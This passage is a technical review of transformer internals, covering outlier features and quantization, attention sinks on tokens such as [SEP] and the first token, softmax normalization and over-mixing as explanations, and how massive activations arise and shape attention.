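All five models in the table also used a softmax whose weights can sum to less than one, and a normalization step with a single learned scale. Both changes were essential, because even with OrthoAdam, restoring the ordinary softmax raised kurtosis to 323 and restoring LayerNorm raised it to 188. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can form without LayerNorm's separate scales, and this result shows that they can also form without ordinary Adam. Outliers seem to have several sources, and removing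 one leaves the others in place.

Kaul and colleagues concluded that heavy attention to the first token and outlier dimensions are unrelated. In longer runs of their GPT-2 model, the new softmax reduced kurtosis at the first token from 515 to 175 but did not lower it at other tokens. OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis at the other tokens from 142 to 20 but had little effect at the first. The causes are therefore distinct, but not independent in every model. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis at the other tokens (170.0 to 169.5), but OrthoAdam and the new softmax together reduced it to 6.9.

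*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024) reports further evidence from SOAP, an optimizer that does not simply rescale each weight separately. In a 125-million-parameter model trained with SOAP and a new transformer block that has no normalization, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. With Adam and the usual block, it raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. This comparison changes both the optimizer and the block, but the paper found that each change reduces outliers, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

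### Removing outliers after training or preventing them

If outliers align with single dimensions as a side effect, engineers can undo that alignment in a finished model. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the hidden states and builds the rotation into the weights, so the output stays the same. An outlier of 60 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions adds only about 0.94 to each. The 4-bit models kept 99% of their accuracy on a set of standard tasks. But *OffQ* (2026) still describes 4-bit storage as unreliable after such rotations, because the values still vary widely. It proposes turning the outliers into shared offsets that quantization can subtract.

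Other groups have tried to stop outliers from forming. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that outliers appear early in training. Its method simulated quantization during training and penalized high kurtosis, producing a 4-bit model with one billion parameters that was competitive with a 16-bit one. In 2025, Park, Lee and colleagues introduced outlier-safe pre-training, also aimed at 4-bit models.

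Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, left the architecture and optimizer alone and added a penalty to the training loss, the average of

(|a| / 3)⁴

over all activations a in the outputs of the layers. An activation of 1.5 contributes about 0.06, and one of 30 contributes 10,000. They trained GPT-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters in an 8-bit floating-point format that cannot represent magnitudes above 448. Without the penalty, training collapsed at every size. With it, the largest activation never exceeded 20, and the smallest model's perplexity was 19.3, compared with 20.0 for ordinary 16-bit training. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 12.0, but the team trained no 16-bit model of that size for comparison.

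The ordinary models collapsed partly because the test was deliberately harsh, with a single scale for each matrix. DeepSeek had already used 8-bit arithmetic to train its much larger V3 model, though it needed finer scales and kept sensitive parts in higher precision. The penalty's benefit is clearer when models are quantized after training. Liang and colleagues quantized a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty to eight bits, including its residual stream, and its perplexity rose from 12.4 to 13.1. For the same model trained without the penalty, perplexity rose from 13.8 to 1,873.

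Liang and colleagues also argue that outliers do not depend on the data, because a trained Qwen model produced activations above 1,000 even when given random noise, while an untrained model given real text did not. The trained weights are therefore enough to produce outliers. But those weights were learned from text, so the result does not refute the retraining experiment by Puccetti and colleagues, in which flattening the distribution of token frequencies nearly removed the outliers' effect.

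Liang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test their penalty on the largest models. Ahmadian and colleagues used ordinary methods to train a 52-billion-parameter model, which is more than seven times larger than any model in these later experiments. Outliers remain a concern as training moves to fewer bits, and *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) studies them in a 4-bit format.

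## Why do attention heads attend to tokens that carry little meaning?

In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues attributed outliers to idle attention heads, which gave nearly all their attention to [SEP], full stops and commas. Other researchers had described this pattern in 2019 while looking for grammar in the attention weights of BERT and GPT-2.

### The first reports

Clark and colleagues fed BERT-base 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each for *What Does BERT Look At?*. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. The token occurs twice in each passage, so an even spread of attention would give it about 1/64. Heads in earlier layers attended heavily to [CLS], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. Another version of BERT showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of training.

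Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. They based this on a head in layer 8 that attended to the verb when processing the verb's direct object, but mostly attended to [SEP] when processing words other than nouns. They also considered whether [SEP] might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads processing [SEP] should attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to that same [SEP] or the other one.

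To test this, they measured how quickly BERT's loss L changes when one attention weight changes. Since a head's output for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights αᵢⱼ and value vectors vⱼ,

∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

This gradient is small if the value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. For [SEP], the gradients became very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also became heavy. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] therefore barely changes the loss, as the no-op explanation predicts. But the test covers only small changes to one weight while the others stay fixed, so it does not show what would happen if [SEP] were removed and its attention went to other tokens.

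*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) described the same pattern as vertical stripes. When attention weights are plotted with one row per attending token, a token that every other token attends to appears as a dark column. Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 such plots from fine-tuned BERT models by hand, and 30% showed mainly vertical stripes. The stripes corresponded almost exclusively to [CLS] and [SEP], although the team had expected them to mark words that matter for the task, such as nouns, verbs or negations.

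GPT-2 has neither of these tokens. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that its heads attended to the first token of the sentence instead. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the first token received 57% of the attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. If each token spread its attention equally over the tokens available to it, the first token of a 28-token sentence would get about 14%. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" because heads seemed to attend to the first token by default when nothing else was relevant. Kaul and colleagues later measured a similar share, 52%, in the next larger GPT-2 model.

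### Large weights on short vectors

An attention weight is only half of what determines a token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole vector that each token adds to a head's output:

contribution of token j to token i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. For example, a token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.18, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4.

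On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. For [SEP], the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This is direct evidence for the no-op explanation, which until then had been supported mainly by gradients and a few examples.

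Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT reduces the contribution of common words. More frequent words had shorter vectors (the rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75), while attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency. Special tokens are therefore not alone in having short vectors, but they are unusual in also receiving very large attention weights.

### Leaving the special tokens out

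Researchers studying grammar had good reason to exclude this attention from their analyses. When Clark and colleagues scored heads on grammatical relations, they ignored [SEP] and [CLS] and took the word with the most attention as the head's prediction. They noted in a footnote that ignoring these tokens did not significantly change the accuracy of most heads. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token because it was "not informative".

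Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) questioned this practice in *A Primer in BERTology*, their survey of more than 150 studies of BERT. They named two other studies that excluded special tokens, by Lin and colleagues and by Htut and colleagues. If attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, they wrote, drawing conclusions purely from attention between words "does not seem warranted". They added that the functions of these tokens were not yet well understood.

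The exclusions were openly stated and probably did little harm to the findings about grammar, but they can distort what a head appears to do. If a head puts 95% of its attention on [SEP] and 3% on a verb, ignoring [SEP] makes the verb look like its main target. Leaving the token out of an analysis also makes it easy to assume the model doesn't need it. That assumption proved wrong in 2023, when engineers removed the first tokens from a running model.

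### What happens when the first tokens disappear

When generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text, so a long conversation can exhaust the available memory. An obvious remedy is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. The model should then lose access to the beginning of the text but continue to write normally.

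Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that it breaks down instead. With a window of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Other models also suffered, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Recent tokens only | With the first token | With the first four tokens |
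|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that one or two initial tokens are not enough to restore a model fully, but in this comparison that was true only of Llama-2-7B. They suggested that models spread the role over several tokens if their training texts do not all begin with the same token. This does not explain why a single token was enough for the other three models.

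Xiao and colleagues used the name "attention sinks" for tokens that receive heavy attention despite carrying little meaning. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens along with the sliding window, and perplexity remained stable over texts of four million tokens. It generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as a method that recomputes the whole window for each one. It does not give the model a longer memory, because the model still cannot access text that has left the window. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit Xiao and colleagues with first formally identifying the phenomenon, and treat BERT's attention to [SEP] and [CLS] as another case of it.

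### Why removing an uninformative token does so much damage

The softmax function explains how a token can contribute almost nothing and still be indispensable. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 3 and nine other tokens a score of −2 each:

exp(3) ≈ 20.09

9 × exp(−2) ≈ 1.22

weight of the first token ≈ 20.09 / (20.09 + 1.22) ≈ 0.94

The other nine tokens get about 0.6% each. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about 6% of the average of the other nine value vectors, so the head does almost nothing.

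Once the first token leaves the window, the nine remaining weights must sum to one. Each rises from 0.6% to 11.1%, a factor of about 17, and the head's output grows by the same factor. The head now adds the full average of nine tokens that it had scored as irrelevant. In general, removing a sink with weight w multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − w), so the most idle heads change the most. If many heads in many layers rely on the same token, all of these errors occur at once.

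This also explains why removing a sink causes the collapse even though the gradient test on BERT found that changing attention to [SEP] has little effect. The test changes the weight of [SEP] while holding the others fixed, which does little because [SEP]'s value vector contributes little. When a sink is removed, softmax redistributes its weight to tokens with longer value vectors.

### Position or meaning?

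Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter because of their meaning or their position. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B was 5.60, almost as good as with the original text. They concluded that the tokens' absolute position matters more than their meaning.

Line breaks are an imperfect replacement because they carry little meaning themselves and sometimes act as sinks later in a text. Gu, Pang and colleagues ran a stricter test with sequences of random tokens in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In LLaMA2-7B, 92% of heads met this criterion for natural text and 90% for random tokens. The drop was larger in Mistral-7B, from 97% to 75%, so content has some influence, but a sink does not require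 a meaningful first token.

When Gu and colleagues repeated one token throughout the sequence, the sinks in Mistral and the LLaMA models vanished. These models add no position embeddings to the residual stream, so they can distinguish the first token only because it attends only to itself. If all the tokens are identical, every head averages identical value vectors, so every token ends up with the same hidden state as the first. GPT-2 XL adds position embeddings, which still mark the first token, and sinks remained in 62% of its heads.

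Sinks can also form at positions other than the first. Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings, and changed the training texts. When they put the same token in second or third place in every text, the sink moved there. When they filled the first two places with random tokens, the sink moved mostly to the second. Xiao and colleagues had argued that early tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them. That explains why sinks form near the beginning, but the tokens at the start of the training texts also influence which position becomes the sink.

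### Softmax as a cause

If heads use sinks because their weights must sum to one, sinks should disappear without that requirement. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight separately:

weight(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score(i, j)))

In the sigmoid model, a score of −5 gives a weight of about 0.7% whatever the other scores are, so a head can give every token a low weight. Only 0.44% of heads in this model had a sink, compared with 18.18% in the ordinary model. When the team divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, the share with a sink rose to 30.24%. This comparison tests the effect of normalization while keeping the sigmoid.

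| Model | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small, softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Small, sigmoid without normalization | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Small, sigmoid with normalization | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion parameters, softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion parameters, sigmoid without normalization | 2.46% | 3.10 |

After training, Gu and colleagues rescaled the unnormalized weights to sum to one so that they could compare the models. The losses show that models of this size can predict as well, or nearly as well, without sinks. The team did not train larger models this way, and said that sinks stem "at least partially" from normalization.

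Another experiment shows that a sink's value vector doesn't matter as long as it is small. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, which became a sink in 73% of heads, and the loss hardly changed. As the team lengthened the fixed value vector, attention moved back to the first token. At the greatest length in one series of models, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was a sink in 26%. Attention accumulated where it added least to the output, as a no-op requires. Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, a constant that absorbs attention without passing on information.

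### Preventing tokens from becoming too similar

Normalization explains why an idle head needs a sink, but not why so many heads are idle. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. If attention blends tokens too strongly over many layers, their hidden states become too similar for the model to distinguish.

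In a simplified picture, each layer moves every hidden state a fraction λ of the way towards the average of all tokens, which multiplies the differences between tokens by 1 − λ. After 32 layers, 3% of the original differences remain if λ = 0.1, and 72% if λ = 0.01. Real models also have feed-forward blocks and value matrices, which can increase the differences again.

Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on how far a small change to one token can spread:

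‖∂xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ᾱ⁽¹⁾ᾱ⁽²⁾ … ᾱ⁽ᴸ⁾

The left side measures how strongly the final state of token j depends on the initial state of token i. The sum runs over all paths from i to j through the L layers. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for the residual stream. C limits how much a layer can amplify a change. If most attention goes to the first token, the weights between the other tokens are small, and so is the upper bound. A smaller upper bound permits less mixing but does not prove that less occurs.

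The team therefore changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token, which normally serves as the sink. But removing that token may also damage the model in other ways. The team had trained a small model with the token always in first place, and removing it there eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. It is therefore hard to know how much of the extra spread in Gemma comes from the missing sink and how much from other damage.

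Their theory also predicts that sinks become more common with longer texts and larger models. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text, split into pieces of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with pieces of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

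The text-length experiment is the better evidence because it changes only one condition, but it does not show that over-mixing is the reason. A head that detects a rare pattern might also need a stronger sink when there are more irrelevant tokens to suppress. The trend with model size is less general than the Llama figures suggest. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues examined, only Pythia had clearly more sinks in its larger models.

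Kovaleva and colleagues had also found that some mixing does no harm. When they forced BERT heads to attend equally to all tokens, the opposite of a sink, accuracy sometimes improved, by up to 3.2 points when they changed a whole layer. This could be consistent with Barbero and colleagues' theory because BERT-base has only 12 layers and the inputs were short. The theory would be harder to defend if large models stayed accurate after the same change to many layers at once.

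### How far the two accounts agree

Gu and Barbero, whose teams overlap, agree that a sink absorbs attention and adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the shortest value vector in the text. Clark and colleagues had seen essentially the same behaviour in BERT, where a head attended to [SEP] when it was not processing a direct object.

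Researchers disagree on whether models need attention sinks. Gu and colleagues left open whether sinks improve performance, and their models with sigmoid attention did about as well without them. Barbero and colleagues call sinks necessary for learning to use long contexts. Both can be right if models need heads that can be idle, since a sigmoid head can be idle without a sink.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) supports this reading mathematically. It studies a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model that uses ReLU attention without normalization can solve the task with no attention on the first token. For softmax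 models with several layers, the paper proves only that a sink occurs in at least one layer and position.

A head could also avoid mixing if each token attended only to itself. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, found such heads in real models, though they made up only 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. A head can therefore prevent over-mixing without a sink. But a token that attends to itself still adds its own value vector to the residual stream, and the team proved that, under mild conditions, a softmax head can output exactly zero only with a sink.

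Súkeník and colleagues also offer a reason why sinks are more common than heads where each token attends to itself. Sinks usually need smaller weights, so weight decay penalizes them less. In an idealized case with n token vectors at right angles, the penalty on the matrix that produces the scores grows with √n for a sink and with n when tokens attend to themselves. For 1,024 tokens, the penalties are 32 and 1,024 units. The team also tested the main assumption behind the over-mixing account, that more even attention makes tokens more similar. This was true in most heads of the trained models they examined, although their theory allows value matrices to prevent it.

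The no-op explanation is therefore well supported, and normalization is the best-supported reason why softmax models implement no-ops with sinks. Over-mixing is a plausible reason why large models need so many idle heads, but the evidence for it is less direct.

A separate question is how a network gives one token a key that attracts so many queries. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that hidden states reorganize about two or three layers before a sink appears, and that altering those states can change whether later layers form one. Gu and colleagues found that in the early layers of LLaMA3-8B, a few massive activations give the first token's hidden state a much larger norm than those of other tokens.

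## What are massive activations, and how do they produce attention sinks?

Gu and colleagues saw a few huge values at the first token of LLaMA3-8B. Sun, Chen and colleagues had described such values earlier in 2024 and named them "massive activations". Timkey and van Schijndel had already seen activations of up to 3,000 in GPT-2 in 2021, but they were studying whole dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked at single activations and found that two of them could account for nearly all of a hidden state's size.

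By their definition, an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in the same layer. They call the definition loose. It picks out very few values, always in the same dimensions of a given model:

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Largest activation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
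| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | First token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The largest activations in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000. The dimensions where massive activations appear are stable enough to hint that one model derives from another. Mixtral and Mistral-7B both have them in dimension 2070, which suggested to the team that Mixtral may derive from Mistral-7B.

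Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

### Replacing them with zero or with their average

To find out whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation continue. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests:

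| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations destroyed LLaMA2-7B's performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts did almost no harm, although those averages contained no information about the text being processed. The model therefore needs the values to be large but makes almost no use of how they vary. Earlier ablations of outlier dimensions in BERT only set values to zero, so they could not show whether the model needed the values to be large or used their variation.

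Massive activations behave like a bias, the term b in the linear function y = Wx + b that does not depend on the input. If one coordinate of x always has the value c, it adds c times the corresponding column of W to every output, which has the same effect as adding that vector to b. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B are close to constant, averaging 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0.

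They also produce a constant inside the attention block. Tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention in later layers, and a head's output for token k can be split accordingly:

output(k) = Σᵢ∈C weight(k, i) · vᵢ + Σᵢ∉C weight(k, i) · vᵢ

Here C is the set of tokens with massive activations. For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." it contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly the same vector for every later token, and very similar across texts. This is compatible with the no-op explanation as long as the vector is short.

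### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, are distinct from the outlier features that make quantization difficult. Using the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues, they found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them was a dimension with massive activations.

The criteria partly guarantee this result, because they require large values at more than 6% of tokens. In test texts of 4,096 tokens, one or two massive activations occur at less than 0.05% of tokens. The result still shows that dimensions such as 1415 are mostly unremarkable at other tokens.

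The distinction is less clear in the model's weights. A 2023 study of LLaMA2-13B found an unusually large normalization weight in dimension 2100, like those in BERT's outlier dimensions, and zeroing it made the model collapse. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that dimension 2100 is also one of the two with massive activations. So a dimension can have an outlier weight even if its activations are extreme at only one token.

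Later papers often blur the distinction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit Dettmers and colleagues with first identifying massive activations, and they trace attention sinks back to BERT's outlier dimensions. The distinction is worth keeping because, in the GPT-2 experiments of Kaul and colleagues, extreme values at the first token had different causes from those at other tokens.

### How a spike forms

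Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who call massive activations spikes, also give the most detailed account of how they arise. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. The spike appears in block 4, which is the feed-forward block of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the same layer.

The process starts with the first token's isolation. Because it can attend only to itself, the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

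attention output for the first token = W_VO · h̃₁

where h̃₁ is the token's normalized hidden state and W_VO combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. Later tokens receive a mixture that depends on the text. The first token's hidden state depends only on which token it is, so the researchers could test the whole vocabulary. Of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens, 31,887 produced a spike in first position, though they rarely did so elsewhere. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed from their random starting values.

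Full stops and line breaks are isolated in a similar way. Their initial vectors point in almost the same direction as the vector of learned scales in the normalization step, so they are unusually large after normalization. As a result, in many early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever came before.

Training must have found weights that turn thousands of different words in a similar direction, because a matrix does not do this merely by being fixed. These weights can act on the first token without affecting most other tokens because the first token is isolated.

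The feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. In Llama models this block computes two linear functions of its input, passes one of them through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results entry by entry:

F(h̃) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ W_up h̃)

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x))

For clearly positive numbers SiLU changes little (5 becomes 4.97), while clearly negative ones nearly vanish (−5 becomes −0.03). Where SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, each entry is a product of two linear functions, so doubling the input quadruples the output. Output dimension k is then approximately

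F(h̃)ₖ ≈ h̃ᵀ Sₖ h̃

for a symmetric matrix Sₖ that depends only on the weights. In most dimensions Sₖ has no dominant direction. In the spike dimensions, one direction s of length 1 accounts for nearly all of its effect, with a strength λ (its largest eigenvalue), so that

F(h̃)ₖ ≈ λ (s · h̃)²

The normalized state has length √d. If θ is the angle between it and s, then s · h̃ = √d cos θ, and

F(h̃)ₖ ≈ λ d cos²θ

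The paper gives the last step as λ√d cos θ, which omits the squares and does not follow from the line before it. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average value of cos²θ for a random direction is 1/4,096. With λ = 1, the output is therefore about 1 for a token pointing in a random direction and 2,621 for a token with cos θ = 0.8.

The spike dimensions share almost the same direction s, so they rise together, in proportions set by their values of λ. The four largest activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B fit this well. The ratio of the first to the second is 2,622 / 1,547 ≈ 1.69, and the ratio of the third to the fourth is 802 / 477 ≈ 1.68. The first pair probably belongs to the first token and the second pair to the full stop. If so, the activations have nearly the same proportions in both tokens but differ in size.

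### How the spike persists and disappears

The spike stays in the residual stream until one or more blocks near the end of the network cancel it by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Blocks in the middle of the network add values to the spike dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. In Llama 2 7B, the cancellation happens in block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, which explains why Sun, Chen and colleagues saw constant values only up to layer 30.

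Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and fall in the other Llama and Qwen models they examined. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the spike appears in block 14 and disappears in blocks 70 and 72. The cancellation is probably useful because the model also has to predict what follows the first token, and a spike that remained at the final normalization would obscure which token came first.

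### What normalization does to a spike

Because of normalization, no block receives a value in the thousands. Take a first token with spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, and magnitudes of about 0.5 in the other 4,094 dimensions. Its length is

√(2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.5²) ≈ 2,968

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by √4,096 / 2,968 ≈ 0.0216. The table also shows a full stop with the smaller pair of spikes, and an ordinary token:

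| Token | First spike dimension | Second spike dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, before | 2,557 | −1,507 | about 0.5 |
| First token, after | 55.1 | −32.5 | about 0.01 |
| Full stop, before | 802 | −477 | about 0.5 |
| Full stop, after | 55.0 | −32.7 | about 0.03 |
| Ordinary token, before | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Ordinary token, after | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |

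The first token's spikes are three times as large as the full stop's, but normalization makes the two tokens' vectors almost identical. Even if their other 4,094 values are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.999. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that similarities between tokens with spikes varied much more before the spikes appeared and were close to 1 afterward.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by its key matrix. Because almost everything except the two spikes has disappeared, the key is approximately

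k ≈ 55 w₁ − 32 w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the rows of the key matrix for the two spike dimensions. This key is nearly the same for every text, apart from the rotation that marks position. A head can therefore learn queries that match it, and get a reliable place to put attention it does not need elsewhere.

Normalization gives the spike token the same length as any other token, 64 in this example. This counts against the simpler explanation that a huge activation produces a huge key, which then produces a huge score. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in roughly this way. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the average scores for these tokens were only slightly positive. The tokens attracted attention because many other scores were negative. Attention depends on the gap between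 scores, and a constant key makes that gap easier to maintain.

The spike does not produce a sink in every head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that queries in heads with a sink were closer to the constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while queries in heads without one were about equally close to both.

The calculation also suggests why zeroing the spikes does so much damage. Without them, the first token's other values are about 1 after normalization, instead of about 0.01. The token then resembles an ordinary one in later layers, and its key differs from the one those layers were trained with. Many heads probably lose their sink at once, much as they do when a sliding window drops the first tokens.

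### One direction, one dimension or one layer?

The approximation that SiLU leaves its input unchanged holds in some models but not others. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the values before and after SiLU for spike tokens in six models, using cosine similarity and length ratio. Both would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

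The researchers propose that a single dimension of the feed-forward block's input triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is dimension 894. For the first token of one random sequence, this dimension had a value of 8.8 and no other exceeded 2. The researchers also gave the block random inputs and moved the largest value into dimension 894, which produced massive activations. Moving it into either of two other dimensions did not.

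Their mathematics leads back to a quadratic. If the trigger dimension has a large value x, the output approaches

F ≈ x² Σⱼ αⱼ ωⱼ

where ωⱼ is the direction that neuron j writes to the residual stream and αⱼ depends on the weights. For a positive trigger, the sum includes only neurons with a positive gate weight, because SiLU switches off the others. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared αⱼ, and the direction it writes already has the shape of the spike.

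The two accounts are more similar than Mao and colleagues suggest. A dimension is one kind of direction, and in both accounts the output of a few neurons grows with the square of the input. The SiLU comparison covers every neuron in the block, so SiLU could still leave the input to those few neurons nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues' account is more general because it requires only that the neurons that write the spike be switched on.

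But their claim that one dimension controls the spike seems too strong. When they set dimension 894 to −7.5 or lower for the first token, that token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including those between −0.8 and 1.0, the range the dimension had at the other tokens. Since a normal value did not remove the sink, either other dimensions can also trigger the spike or the sink does not depend entirely on the spike.

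Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, emphasize the layer where the spike appears, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They argue that the normalization step contributes to the spike along with the feed-forward block. The normalization step's learned scales at layer 7 amplify the first token far more than other tokens. Removing this step shrank the spike but did not eliminate it. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded later. These results are compatible with the quadratic account, in which the learned scales are part of the weights.

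In Qwen2.5 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two blocks add to the spike, rather than a single layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Shi and colleagues name layer 6, while Mao and colleagues found the spike in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Different criteria may explain this difference, since Shi and colleagues note that the first token's norm keeps growing after layer 6.

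### Why would training produce such large values?

If normalization hides the size of a spike from every block, it is unclear why training makes it so large. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the gradients, the signals that tell training how to change each weight. These signals travel backwards through the network, and attention weights route them too. If gₜ is the gradient at a head's output for token t, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

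gradient at vₛ = Σₜ weight(t, s) · gₜ

A sink receives a large attention weight from many later tokens, so it also collects many of their gradients. The researchers call this a gradient sink. In six models, gradients at the first token were typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average for other early tokens.

The size of the hidden state matters here because the gradient has to pass back through RMSNorm, which can multiply it by at most

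max |γ| / rms(h)

where γ contains the learned scales and rms(h) is the length of the hidden state divided by √d. In the example above, this is 2,968 / 64 ≈ 46 for the first token and 0.5 for an ordinary one. The spike therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about 93, roughly enough to offset the strongest gradient concentrations they measured.

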